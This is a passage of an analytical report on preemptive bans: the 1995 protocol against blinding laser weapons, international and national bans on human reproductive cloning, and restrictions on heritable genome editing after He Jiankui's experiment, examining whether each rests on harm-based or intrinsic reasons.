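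Part of this reasoning is intrinsic. An enemy may lawfully kill a soldier in battle, but cruelty to that soldier is still wrong. Under the Lieber Code, the rules that the US government issued to its army in 1863, military necessity could not justify inflicting suffering for its own sake. But to decide whether suffering is "unnecessary", lawyers also have to weigh the injury against the military advantage and ask whether a less harmful weapon would do the same job. A laser might pass this test if it achieved something no other weapon could, but it would fail if it only did what a rifle does. The answer can therefore change with medicine, tactics or the other weapons available, as it would for a harm-based reason.

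Doswald-Beck found many officials sceptical of the idea. They accepted that armies should spare civilians, but not that there were limits on the harm armies could do to soldiers during the fighting. The fact that lasers were neither deadly nor indiscriminate made the case for a ban harder to argue.

Supporters of a ban also appealed to the Martens clause, a passage in the treaties on war under which "the dictates of public conscience" protect people where no specific rule exists. This argument does not require casualty statistics. Peters observes that states banned gas and exploding bullets without any objective analysis of suffering, because they found these weapons horrific.

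### The American opinion of 1988

US military lawyers concluded that blinding lasers did not violate the unnecessary suffering standard. The United States' *Memorandum of Law* (1988), prepared by the Army lawyer W. Hays Parks, rests on a comparison with bullets, mines and shell fragments, which had blinded American soldiers in both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. Because these weapons also frequently killed, Parks concluded that laser injuries were more humane. He added that no law required wounds to heal by the end of a war, and that US disability tables ranked blindness as equal to other permanent disabilities.

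Parks also argued that a ban would be inconsistent. Under a ban, soldiers who aimed a laser rangefinder at an enemy tank could lawfully blind troops riding on it, but they could not aim a laser at a soldier walking ten metres away. Finally, he treated the failure of Sweden's proposals as a sign that the weapons were legal, because nobody would need a new rule against something already forbidden.

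The comparison with other weapons is the weakest part of the argument. Shell fragments blind some of the people they hit, while a laser aimed at the eyes is meant to blind nearly all of them. The comparison is still weak if blindness is ranked equal to other disabilities, because the calculation above already ranks it that way. Sweden's failure also proves little, because states often write down rules they believe already exist. The tank example is harder to answer. The law of war does distinguish deliberate harm from side effects, as when it permits an attack on a military target that may also kill civilians nearby. But Parks could reply that civilians are never lawful targets, whereas the soldier beside the tank is one.

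### What changed American policy in 1995

France asked in February 1993 for a conference to review the CCW, and most governments wanted it to deal with landmines. Sweden pressed for the organisers to leave room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on blinding lasers, and the United States was the only delegation to oppose any such protocol. The conference was likely to require consensus, so American opposition could have blocked the protocol. In February, President Bill Clinton told members of Congress that talks on lasers might distract from landmines.

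That spring, the Chinese company Norinco displayed a tripod-mounted "laser disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. Norinco promised in its sales leaflet that the device would "injure or dizzy" enemy eyes, and put its range for direct eye injury at two to three kilometres. The US Army was also about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted device that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these two products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer dismiss blinding lasers as a problem for the distant future.

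In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. The report, the press coverage and further approaches from the ICRC prompted a high-level review at the Pentagon. Senator Patrick Leahy and two congressmen, Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums, had already written to the administration in support of a ban. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress signed a similar letter to Defense Secretary William Perry.

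Perry announced on 1 September that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and that it supported negotiations. The day before, the military had awarded a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS units and 25 training versions, part of a plan to buy about 2,500. The Pentagon cancelled the programme on 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the protocol.

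Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said the policy changed because many people were uncomfortable with blinding, "whether legal or not", and because there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. The weapons needed a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weakened the beam, and a gunner who missed could not easily tell by how much. The Pentagon also had a strategic reason for the change. The Marine Corps feared that enemy lasers would make it dangerous to use binoculars, and a Pentagon briefing presented the cancellation of the LCMS as a chance to stop the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon".

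Low military value made the decision easier, as it had with Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons. But the Army wanted the LCMS enough to order it, and Perry's narrow wording could have allowed it to continue because the Pentagon described it as a device for attacking optical equipment. Human Rights Watch suspected in September that he had chosen the wording for that purpose. The LCMS was canceled a month later, which is fairly good evidence that the negotiations, and the embarrassment of buying such a weapon during them, restrained the United States.

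### What the protocol forbids

Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The American delegation took this to include weapons that also had other functions, but the French understood "specifically" to mean exclusively. The ICRC argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word, and the final text expressly covers weapons whether blinding is their only combat function or one of several. The article protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It also forbids transferring the weapons to anyone. Austria had proposed this because a party could otherwise supply a country outside the protocol.

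Article 2 requires states using any other military laser to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding people, including by training their forces. An earlier draft would have prohibited using laser beams against eyesight "as a method of warfare". Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Germany's delegation answered that the real concern was the victims, not potential war criminals. The compromise places the duty on the state and is weaker than a plain prohibition on deliberate blinding.

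Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. The exemption makes sense for a rangefinder beam that happens to cross someone's eyes. Binoculars are a harder case because they concentrate the beam on the retina without being damaged themselves. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is direct and deliberate, so the exemption cannot apply. Peters agrees that the injury is not incidental, but sees the clause as a significant exemption for weapons that in fact target the eye. Either way, the text protects a soldier wearing glasses more clearly than one looking through binoculars.

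Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of sight. It sets the threshold at visual acuity below 20/200, meaning a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. An eye specialist told the delegates that this scale measures blur, as in cataracts, whereas a laser destroys part of the retina. A few delegations insisted on a figure so that they could establish violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed one.

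Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. Rangefinders and laser weapons can have similar power and wavelengths, so inspectors would have had to judge what a device was for. The Biological Weapons Convention bans production without using inspectors, despite a similar difficulty. The delegates in Vienna left production out of the ban and noted that a later conference could return to it.

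Armies therefore remained free to develop, make and stockpile blinding lasers, but not to use or transfer them. They also kept rangefinders, target designators, lasers that disable sensors, dazzlers that temporarily impair sight and lasers powerful enough to kill. In this report's terms, Protocol IV is an absolute ban on a narrow use of lasers.

In November 1995 Parks challenged even that narrow ban in a legal memorandum, arguing that the states had meant to outlaw only mass blinding, not the blinding of individual soldiers. Leahy and Evans protested that this interpretation would make the protocol meaningless. Perry rejected it in May 1996 and said that the department did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use.

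### Would better medicine make the ban obsolete?

Charles Dunlap, a former US Air Force lawyer, argues in Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* that bans on particular technologies become outdated. He says the case against blinding lasers assumes that the lost sight can't be restored, and he points to striking advances in treating blindness. If these continue, the ban may lead armies to kill people they could have blinded instead. Dunlap also considers the ICRC's claim that blindness leaves a person "virtually unable to work or to function independently" insulting to disabled people.

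He is right about that claim, since many blind people work and live independently, but the argument for the ban does not depend on it. On the earlier assumptions, a reliable blinding weapon does more lasting harm than ordinary fire as long as blindness is at least about 28% as bad as death.

Medical progress is also less of a problem for the protocol than Dunlap suggests, because Article 4 covers only blindness with "no prospect of recovery". If doctors could reliably restore sight, a laser that caused curable injuries would fall outside the ban without any amendment. The ban would be harder to apply while a few rich countries had the treatment and most armies did not, because the protocol does not specify which countries' medical care determines whether an injury is curable.

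Dunlap prefers laws based on general principles to laws about particular technologies. The ICRC had proposed such a principle, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Several governments refused to ban blinding without specifying the weapon, so the text had to focus on technology to get their agreement.

Dunlap also finds it odd that states may not use lasers designed to blind but may use lasers designed to kill. His example is a $40 million laser that the US Navy installed on the USS *Ponce* for use against aircraft and small boats. An admiral had said that the Navy would not aim it directly at people, but Dunlap points out that international law does not require this. The ICRC answers that the law also forbids weapons that are certain to kill. A laser that burned to death everyone it hit might therefore break the rule against unnecessary suffering, even though Protocol IV does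 not mention such lasers. This makes the law more consistent, but it does not help a soldier who would rather be blinded than killed.

Someone with an intrinsic objection to blinding could accept that this soldier's preference is reasonable and still support the ban. Yves Sandoz, an ICRC director, took this view at the final session in Vienna when he said that states did not accept deliberate blinding in any circumstances. The protocol does not go that far, because a weapon that blinded people for a month would not meet its definition, however cruel the intention.

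### Has the ban held?

In March 2025, 111 of the 128 parties to the CCW were also parties to Protocol IV, according to the UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025). China joined the protocol in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States in January 2009, according to the United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*. South Korea is in the CCW but has not accepted the protocol. Iran, North Korea and Syria are not in the CCW.

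By mid-1996 there were signs that Norinco had withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale, and Doswald-Beck knew of no evidence that anyone was pursuing other blinding lasers. Compliance since then is much harder to judge because the protocol has no inspectors and no procedure for handling complaints. Austria had proposed that parties consult one another about problems, but the delegates ran out of time to pursue the idea. Since stockpiling is legal, even finding a hidden store would not prove a violation.

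Dazzlers make compliance even harder to assess, because a laser that dazzles at one distance can blind at a shorter one. The ICRC's experts thought soldiers could hardly control the effect in battle. In February 2023 the Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew with a laser. In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea. China disputed both accounts. Neither accuser reported permanent blindness, so these incidents would have breached Article 1 only if the lasers were weapons designed to cause it.

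High-energy lasers used against drones, aircraft or boats may also blind people nearby, since even a scattered reflection from a powerful beam can be dangerous. Article 2 of the protocol requires precautions, but Article 3 exempts such injuries if the use is legitimate. A government could therefore comply with the protocol while its lasers blinded a growing number of people.

The ban has probably had some effect, because at least two blinding weapons were close to sale when states negotiated it and one government cancelled a signed contract. It is uncertain how much the ban has restrained armies since then, because most seemed to have little need for the weapons. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted one day and held no general debate, according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). The parties scheduled a full review of the CCW and its protocols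 for 16 to 20 November 2026. The Vienna delegates had left the question of production to a conference of this kind.

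## Why do so many countries ban human reproductive cloning?

In February 1997 the world learned that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Governments rushed to ban human cloning, or to announce that they already had, as the law professor Henry Greely recalls in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020). These bans were preemptive, like the one on blinding lasers, because nobody was known to have tried the procedure on people.

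The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep took an unfertilised egg and removed its nucleus, which holds almost all of a cell's DNA. They put in the nucleus of a body cell from the ewe they wanted to copy, and used a jolt of electricity to make the egg divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. A surrogate mother then carried the embryo. The method, called nuclear transfer, produces an animal with the same nuclear genes as the donor of the body cell, though a little DNA outside the nucleus comes from the egg. A mature cell uses only the genes it needs for its own job, and the hard part is getting the egg to reset that cell's DNA to a state from which a whole animal can grow.

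Cloning an animal usually fails. The team that cloned Dolly the sheep transferred 277 nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one lamb. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* gives the success rate as 0.36% counting from the eggs, or 3.4% counting from the implanted embryos.

### Safety or dignity

Within days of the news, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for attempts to clone people and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of 18 scientists and non-scientists, ninety days to report. In June 1997 the panel called for a federal law against creating a child by nuclear transfer. In its *Recommendations of the Commission*, the panel said its members had reached consensus because the technique was not safe to use in humans "at this time". They also discussed whether a cloned child would feel less of an individual, and whether cloning would encourage eugenics or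 tempt people to treat others as objects. But they called the psychological harms speculative and left it "an open question" whether the country should eventually allow cloning or ban it for good.

The commission proposed a moratorium and considered it critical that the law expire after three to five years, so that Congress would have to reconsider it. Safety was also the reason its members could most easily agree on. They had found that some religious thinkers considered cloning intrinsically immoral, while others would permit it under strict regulation.

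Clinton's own bill had a five-year limit. According to a Domestic Policy Council file from his White House, the limit would let the government reassess the science and public sentiment, since opinion had already changed about artificial insemination, heart transplants and test-tube babies. Clinton's staff thus thought that the public's moral objections might fade along with the medical ones. Campaigners at the organisation now called the ETC Group objected that "a five year ban is no ban at all", and predicted that the ban would expire just as commercial cloning became possible.

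International bodies instead objected to reproductive cloning on the grounds of human dignity. In November 1997 UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, adopted a declaration on the human genome. Article 11 gives reproductive cloning as an example of practices "contrary to human dignity" that states should not permit. Two months later the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) created a binding ban for the countries that ratify it. The protocol prohibits any attempt to create a person with the same nuclear genes as another, living or dead. It has no expiry date and allows no exceptions, although a party can leave on a little over three months' notice.

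The protocol's drafters based the ban mainly on the idea that deliberately creating genetically identical people makes instruments of them, and cited medical, psychological and social difficulties as a further reason. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) applies a version of the removal test in saying that even a hypothetical case in which a cloned child was not used as an instrument would not be "a sufficient ethical justification" for cloning. The drafters' remaining reason was that everyone has an interest in a random mix of genes, because it is "likely to create more freedom" than a predetermined one. That is a prediction about how cloned people's lives would go, so this part of the case depends on evidence.

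### Is repugnance a reason?

The best-known intrinsic case against cloning comes from Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) starts by observing that almost everyone finds the idea revolting. He concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. His main example is incest between a father and a consenting daughter. Kass argues that people are right to be horrified by it even if they cannot fully justify their horror, and that someone who objected only to the genetic risks of inbreeding would have missed what is wrong with it. He concludes that defenders of cloning must show that the revulsion is mere timidity or superstition.

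Kass trusts reactions to particular cases, and a response to his essay in Econlib (2009) also holds that moral theories should start from simple, concrete examples. But it is hard to tell which revulsion is reliable. Revulsion at incest is trustworthy, but revulsion at the once-shocking medical procedures on the White House's list was not. Kass had earlier objected to test-tube babies, arguing in 1972 that making babies without sex would undermine the support that biological parenthood gives to monogamous marriage. By 1998, by his own figures, tens of thousands of people were using more than 200 assisted-reproduction clinics in the United States. He regards this as moral decline, so it would not persuade him that he had been wrong, but someone who thinks test-tube babies were a good thing has a reason to discount the same reaction to clones.

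People also know a good deal about incest and its victims, whereas in 1997 no one had ever seen a human clone, and many had met the idea only in films and jokes. Psychologists have since run experiments on how widespread repugnance at cloning is. But even universal repugnance would show only that people share the feeling, so Kass's argument depends heavily on the reasons he says can be put into words.

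### The child's identity and open future

Kass argues that a clone would have "a genotype that has already lived", so other people would always compare the child with the original. The parents would do this more than most, because they would have chosen those genes for a reason. He writes that they would have expectations for their child, rather than the hopes ordinary parents have. Philosophers often say the child would lose an open future, meaning the freedom to find out what kind of person to become.

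The usual reply is that identical twins also share their genes, and nobody thinks this harms their dignity. Twin studies summarised in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026) find that twins are alike in many ways but differ in personality, behavior and choices. The protocol's drafters evidently anticipated this reply, since they acknowledged in the preamble that twins occur naturally and objected only to copying people on purpose.

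The reply works against the claim that sharing genes is bad in itself, but less well against Kass's worry about expectations, because twins grow up together and neither can see how the other's life turned out. A clone might know at fifteen that the original went bald at thirty and failed as a musician. However, this harm would come from what the parents and child believe about genes, so it would vary from family to family. Kass admits that parents already burden children with their own broken dreams or a famous father's name, and no country forbids such people to have children. The worry would justify a ban only if the expectations on clones were much heavier, and nobody has been able to test whether they would be.

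Kass argues that genes matter to identity more than defenders of cloning admit. He notes that the same people who say a clone of the actor Mel Gibson would not be Mel Gibson also insist that nobody should clone him without his consent. Kass infers that Gibson would have no grounds to object if his genes were not him. But Gibson could object for other reasons. A man can refuse to let a clinic use his sperm without believing that the resulting child would be him. He may not want to become a parent, or may think that others have no right to use his body for their own plans.

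Every argument based on harm to the child faces a further problem. A particular clone could not have existed without being cloned, so it is hard to say that cloning made the child worse off unless the child's life is not worth living. Kass dismisses this as cleverness and replies that parents can plainly harm a child in conceiving it, for instance by passing on HIV. But the cases differ, because a child who catches HIV from a parent might have existed without the infection. An intrinsic objection avoids the problem, since it can condemn what the parents do without showing that anyone is worse off.

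### The child as a product

Kass argues that cloning turns procreation into manufacture. In ordinary reproduction, he says, two people give life to a child through what they are and accept whatever child they get, whereas in cloning they produce a child according to what they intend. A maker stands above the thing made, so the parents would no longer relate to the child as one human being to another. Kass considers this dehumanizing "no matter how good the product". According to Lin's summary, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes a related objection that people made to someone else's plan could not see themselves as the sole authors of their own lives.

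Ruth Macklin, one of the two bioethicists who defended cloning before the US commission, answered that what matters is whether the parents love and raise the child as they would any other. On this view, an infertile couple who cloned the husband to have a genetically related child would no more treat that child as a product than a couple who used a sperm donor would. Kass would say that Macklin considers the parents' feelings but ignores the act itself. Neither side can refute the other with evidence, as expected when a reason is intrinsic.

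Kass's argument is more open to the charge of inconsistency. He says that IVF and genetic testing of embryos began the move toward manufacturing children, so he must explain why the ban should start at cloning. Part of his answer is that cloning fixes all of the child's genes, while screening only avoids disease. He does not object in principle to gene therapy that serves health, and he considers even changes to eggs and sperm less radical than cloning. But a couple who clone a healthy relative to avoid passing on a fatal disease would also be acting for health reasons.

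Kass also argues that banning cloning would help hold the line against later practices. Defenders of donor insemination once promised that society could accept it and still refuse more ambitious practices, Kass writes, and now they cite it as a precedent for cloning. He expects cloning to become a precedent in the same way. He imagines an infertile couple who come to a clinic to clone one of themselves, and a doctor, also part-owner of the company, who shows them a catalogue of healthier and more talented donors. If people have a right to a child of their own choosing, he thinks, there is no principle for refusing the couple one of those donors.

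### What if cloning became safe?

Kass also applied the removal test to the US commission. Once cloning carried little risk to the child's body, he wrote, the commission would have "not one agreed-upon reason to object". He thought this was too weak a basis for a lasting ban. The cloning of monkeys, the animals most closely related to humans in which the method has worked, comes closest to testing this prediction.

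A Shanghai team produced Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, the first two monkeys cloned by somatic cell nuclear transfer, in late 2017, using cells from an aborted fetus. CGTN's *Chinese scientists clone monkeys in world first* gives the number of embryos and surrogates. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) then described five clones of a young adult macaque. Rhesus monkeys were harder to clone. In *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (2024), Liao, Zhang and colleagues first tried the existing method, but the only newborn died within a day. They traced many of the failures to faulty placentas. They then moved the inner cells of cloned embryos, which form the body, into the outer shells of normally fertilised embryos, which form the placenta. This produced one healthy male, who was still alive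 more than two years later.

| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnant surrogates | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques, first clones | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaques, gene-edited | 325 | 65 | 16 | 5 |
| Rhesus, existing method | 484 | 96 | 22 | 1 (died) |
| Rhesus, new placenta method | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

In the gene-edited group, each live birth took 65 embryos and 13 surrogates, and 11 of the 16 pregnancies failed. No ethics committee would accept those odds for women. The new rhesus method looks far more efficient, but the team started with 113 cloned eggs and had one success, which is too few to establish a rate. The method would remove a medical objection to cloning people, but it would add a moral one because each attempt would require taking apart a second, normally conceived embryo. *Molecular Mechanisms of Somatic Cell Cloning and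 Other Assisted Reproductive Technologies* (Samiec, 2024) reports that across 25 cloned mammal species, 0.1% to 5% of reconstructed eggs become live offspring.

The safety objection still holds, so no country has yet had to decide what to do without it. But some evidence suggests that safety was not the main reason for many people. In Science News' *Dolly Was Lucky*, cloning researcher Colman presents data from several groups in which 95 to 100% of the cloned pigs, cows and sheep that survived to birth were thriving. He suggests that his colleagues exaggerated the ill health of clones because most of them abhorred the idea of cloning people. If he is right, some scientists were using safety to defend a conclusion they had reached on other grounds. The New Atlantis' *Recommendations*, a later American statement, gives the reasons in the opposite order to the 1997 commission, first calling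 cloning children "inherently unethical" and then adding the danger to the child.

Another of Kass's arguments makes the safety objection very hard to overcome. He says that animal experiments can never fully show that cloning is safe for humans, and that the first human trial would be an unethical experiment on a child who could not consent, so we cannot ethically find out whether it works. Applied strictly, this argument would also have ruled out the first test-tube baby. The commission was less strict and recommended that, if cloning ever became legal, research trials with independent review and informed consent should come first.

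### Why the UN talks produced no treaty

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to negotiate a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. No government was defending the practice, so they had reason to expect an easy success. The talks failed over a different use of the same technique, known as research or therapeutic cloning. Scientists hoped to grow cloned embryos for a few days and take stem cells from them, which might provide tissue that a patient's immune system would not reject.

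Belgium led the countries that wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. The InterAcademy Panel's 63 science academies took the same position, as Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*. Costa Rica's rival text covered all human cloning, and the United States supported a total ban. The American delegate said that producing cloned embryos for immediate destruction was "an equal affront to human life and dignity", as quoted in *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*, a bulletin from C-Fam, a group that campaigns on family issues. Some states feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly endorse cloning for research, according to Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*.

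Kass also wanted a total ban, but his reason was to prevent reproductive cloning. He saw no objection in principle to research on cloned embryos beyond those that apply to any embryo research. But he thought laboratories could pass frozen clones around without detection, and somebody would eventually implant one. Banning the creation of cloned embryos would build "a fence around the law". A supporter of this argument could have accepted a narrower treaty with good enough safeguards against implantation, but those safeguards would not have addressed the objection of a government that considered destroying embryos wrong in itself.

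In November 2004 the negotiators gave up on a treaty and agreed to work on a non-binding declaration, which Italy had proposed, but they could not agree on that either. The central paragraph of the resulting text, the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005), asks states to ban all types of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which condemns all cloning, or "to the extent that", which leaves each country to decide which forms are incompatible. One diplomat told McCook (*UN bans reproductive cloning*) that the ambiguity was intentional.

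The General Assembly's legal committee approved the declaration in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) reports that a Belgian proposal to replace the central paragraph narrowly failed, by 52 votes to 55. Britain, China and Japan voted against the declaration because they read it as a possible ban on research. Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning at home but voted no because it saw little merit in a non-binding text. Germany voted yes but regretted that fewer than half of the UN's members supported the declaration. On 8 March the full Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, still with the support of fewer than half of the 191 members.

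This declaration, which AI campaigners now cite as a precedent, records a failure to agree on a ban that almost everyone wanted. Singapore's delegate said that all states found reproductive cloning abhorrent, and complained that opponents of medical research had "hijacked" the issue. The word "dignity" had helped UNESCO and the Council of Europe reach agreement in 1997 and 1998, when its meaning was left vague, but it divided delegates once they had to decide whether an embryo a few days old has dignity. Intrinsic reasons also made compromise harder, because a state that regards two acts as equally wrong gains little by banning one and appearing to permit the other.

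UNESCO tried again in 2008, when its working group recommended a convention. The group called the idea premature in 2009 but returned to it in 2010. The agency dropped the subject in 2011, after the outgoing chair of its bioethics committee said consensus would never be possible because the dispute was about the status of the embryo. By then, some committee members also doubted that the fear that cloned children would be trapped by their genes was a strong enough argument against reproductive cloning itself. The committee called for a ban again in 2015, but Langlois found no practical progress.

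### How much has the ban prevented?

Without a global treaty, the ban consists of national laws. About 46 countries, less than a quarter of the world's total, have formally banned human cloning, according to *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated tally by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group. Others restrict cloning less formally. China, for example, used ministerial regulations, according to the 2004 survey *Variations and voids*. By 2017, 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had ratified its protocol against human cloning.

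The United States is the most important country without a national ban. In 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to ban the creation of any cloned human embryo, but the matching Senate bill never reached a vote, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. Senators had already disagreed in 1998, when one bill proposed a ban on all human cloning and another proposed a ten-year ban only on implanting cloned embryos. Congress was divided over research much as the UN was. Still, the Food and Drug Administration stopped a human cloning project in West Virginia.

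Many laws also define cloning by the technique that produced Dolly, so newer methods may fall outside them. *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice* describes the possibility of making an egg and a sperm from one person's cells and combining them. The child would have only one genetic parent but would not be an exact copy. The cloning laws of Australia and Singapore do not cover embryos formed by fertilisation, as this one would be.

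Several people have said they would clone a human being, or that they had. The gynaecologists Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos claimed to have started pregnancies but never announced a birth. The West Virginia laboratory belonged to the Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believed aliens had told them to clone people. Their company, Clonaid, moved to the Bahamas, announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve in December 2002, and claimed 14 clones by 2004. It allowed no independent tests, and hardly anyone believes its claims. In 2004, Hwang Woo Suk in South Korea reported obtaining stem cells from cloned human embryos, but his results were fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon was the first to actually do this, in 2013.

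Mitalipov did not try to start a pregnancy, and in 2020 Greely knew of nobody who had. Kass had predicted that cloned embryos in laboratories would make cloned babies much more likely. So far that has not happened, even though countries such as Britain and Japan permitted the research. But the prediction has not been tested very hard, because in 2007 scientists learned to turn ordinary human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells without using eggs or embryos, which removed much of the reason for making cloned embryos.

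Greely finds it puzzling that people stopped even announcing plans to clone a baby. The law cannot be the whole explanation, because it had changed little in two decades and many countries still had no ban, so a determined cloner could have gone to one of them, as Clonaid did. Low demand probably explains more. Kass himself expected few customers at first because of the cost, the repeated surgery to collect eggs and the number of surrogates. Most infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm instead, and a grieving parent who understands genetics knows that a clone would not bring back a dead child. Greely doubts that many people understand this, but he told Live Science, in *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, that he saw "no good reason" to make human clones.

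Few people have therefore been tempted to break the ban since about 2004. It may have discouraged reputable scientists, who had careers and licences to lose, and the Raëlians did have to leave the United States. But no clinic anywhere could have offered cloning with a reasonable chance of a healthy baby, even if it had been legal. Embryo editing is now a more attractive prospect for people who want to influence their children's genes. Stein reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) that Origin Genomics, a New York startup, hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Its customers would be parents trying to spare a child a serious illness, a much larger and more sympathetic group than people who want a copy of someone.

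## Why is heritable genome editing banned, and is the ban weakening?

Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place in a living cell. Its best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012 and uses a short guide molecule to lead an enzyme to the right stretch of DNA, where the enzyme cuts both strands. Doctors already edit patients' body (somatic) cells, and the patients' children don't inherit these changes. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Casgevy, which treats sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood-forming stem cells.

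A heritable edit can reach every cell of the child, including those that later make eggs or sperm, so descendants can inherit it. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) summarises the views of the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, who stress that these descendants cannot consent and that scientists cannot yet predict all the effects. For example, a gene linked to intelligence may also be linked to anorexia.

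The bans usually cover only starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In Britain and some other countries, scientists may edit embryos in the laboratory as long as they let the embryos die afterwards.

### How the line entered law

In 1982, long before anyone could edit genes precisely, the Council of Europe's assembly derived a "right to inherit a genetic pattern which has not been artificially changed" from the rights to life and dignity. *Is selecting better than modifying?* quotes the passage. The same recommendation accepted exceptions compatible with human rights, even though the right sounds like an intrinsic reason that allows none, and it warned that the right should not hold back gene therapy. American officials were tentative from the start. In 1985 the committee that reviewed gene therapy for the National Institutes of Health said only that it would not consider heritable changes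 "at present".

The Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on human rights and biomedicine, set a binding rule in 1997. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. By 2017, 29 countries had ratified the treaty, according to *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity*. Britain has not signed it.

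Article 13 bans interventions that aim to change the genomes of a person's descendants. It therefore prohibits an edit meant to rid a family of a fatal disease, but allows a cancer treatment that happens to alter a patient's sperm. According to the treaty's official commentary, the underlying fear is that people could deliberately produce individuals, or whole groups, with chosen characteristics. More accurate editing would not address that fear, which is about how people would use a technique that worked. The Council's bioethics committee has since re-examined the article in light of CRISPR and left the wording unchanged. *Genome Editing in Human Gametes and Embryos* discusses this review.

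UNESCO's 1997 declaration calls the human genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense". It condemns reproductive cloning outright, but says only that changes to the germline (eggs, sperm and the embryos they form) "could be" contrary to human dignity.

The reasons for national bans vary. When Germany criminalised heritable changes in 1990, its government gave a harm-based reason, arguing that nobody could develop the technique without experiments on people and that failures would be irreversible. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 106 countries they surveyed prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it.

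The United States has no criminal ban on heritable genome editing, but since December 2015 Congress has attached a rider to the annual budget that bars the FDA from acknowledging applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Nobody can lawfully run such a trial without the FDA, so the rider works as a ban, but Congress gives no reason for it in the text and must renew it or it lapses. The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance on genome editing has fourteen pages on body cells and nothing on embryos, according to the website Live in the Future. An older rider denies federal money to research that creates or destroys embryos, but doesn't stop private companies from funding it.

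### What did people condemn in He Jiankui's experiment?

In November 2018, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited human embryos with CRISPR and that twin girls had been born from them. A third child was born later. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, to make the children resistant to HIV.

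The medical case was weak. The fathers had HIV but the mothers did not, and clinics can already wash a father's sperm to prevent him from infecting his child. He's edits also failed to reproduce the natural CCR5 variant known to protect people from HIV. The summit's organisers called the work irresponsible and criticised its lack of medical need, poor study design, secrecy and failure to protect the participants. A Chinese court later found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. The court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time.

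Religious groups and some bioethicists objected to heritable editing itself, but the organisers criticised only how and when He Jiankui had done it. In the same statement, they proposed working out a responsible path toward clinical trials. They would be unlikely to propose this if they thought editing was wrong in itself, so their reasons were mainly harm-based. The scandal still led China to make implanting edited or cloned embryos a crime in 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

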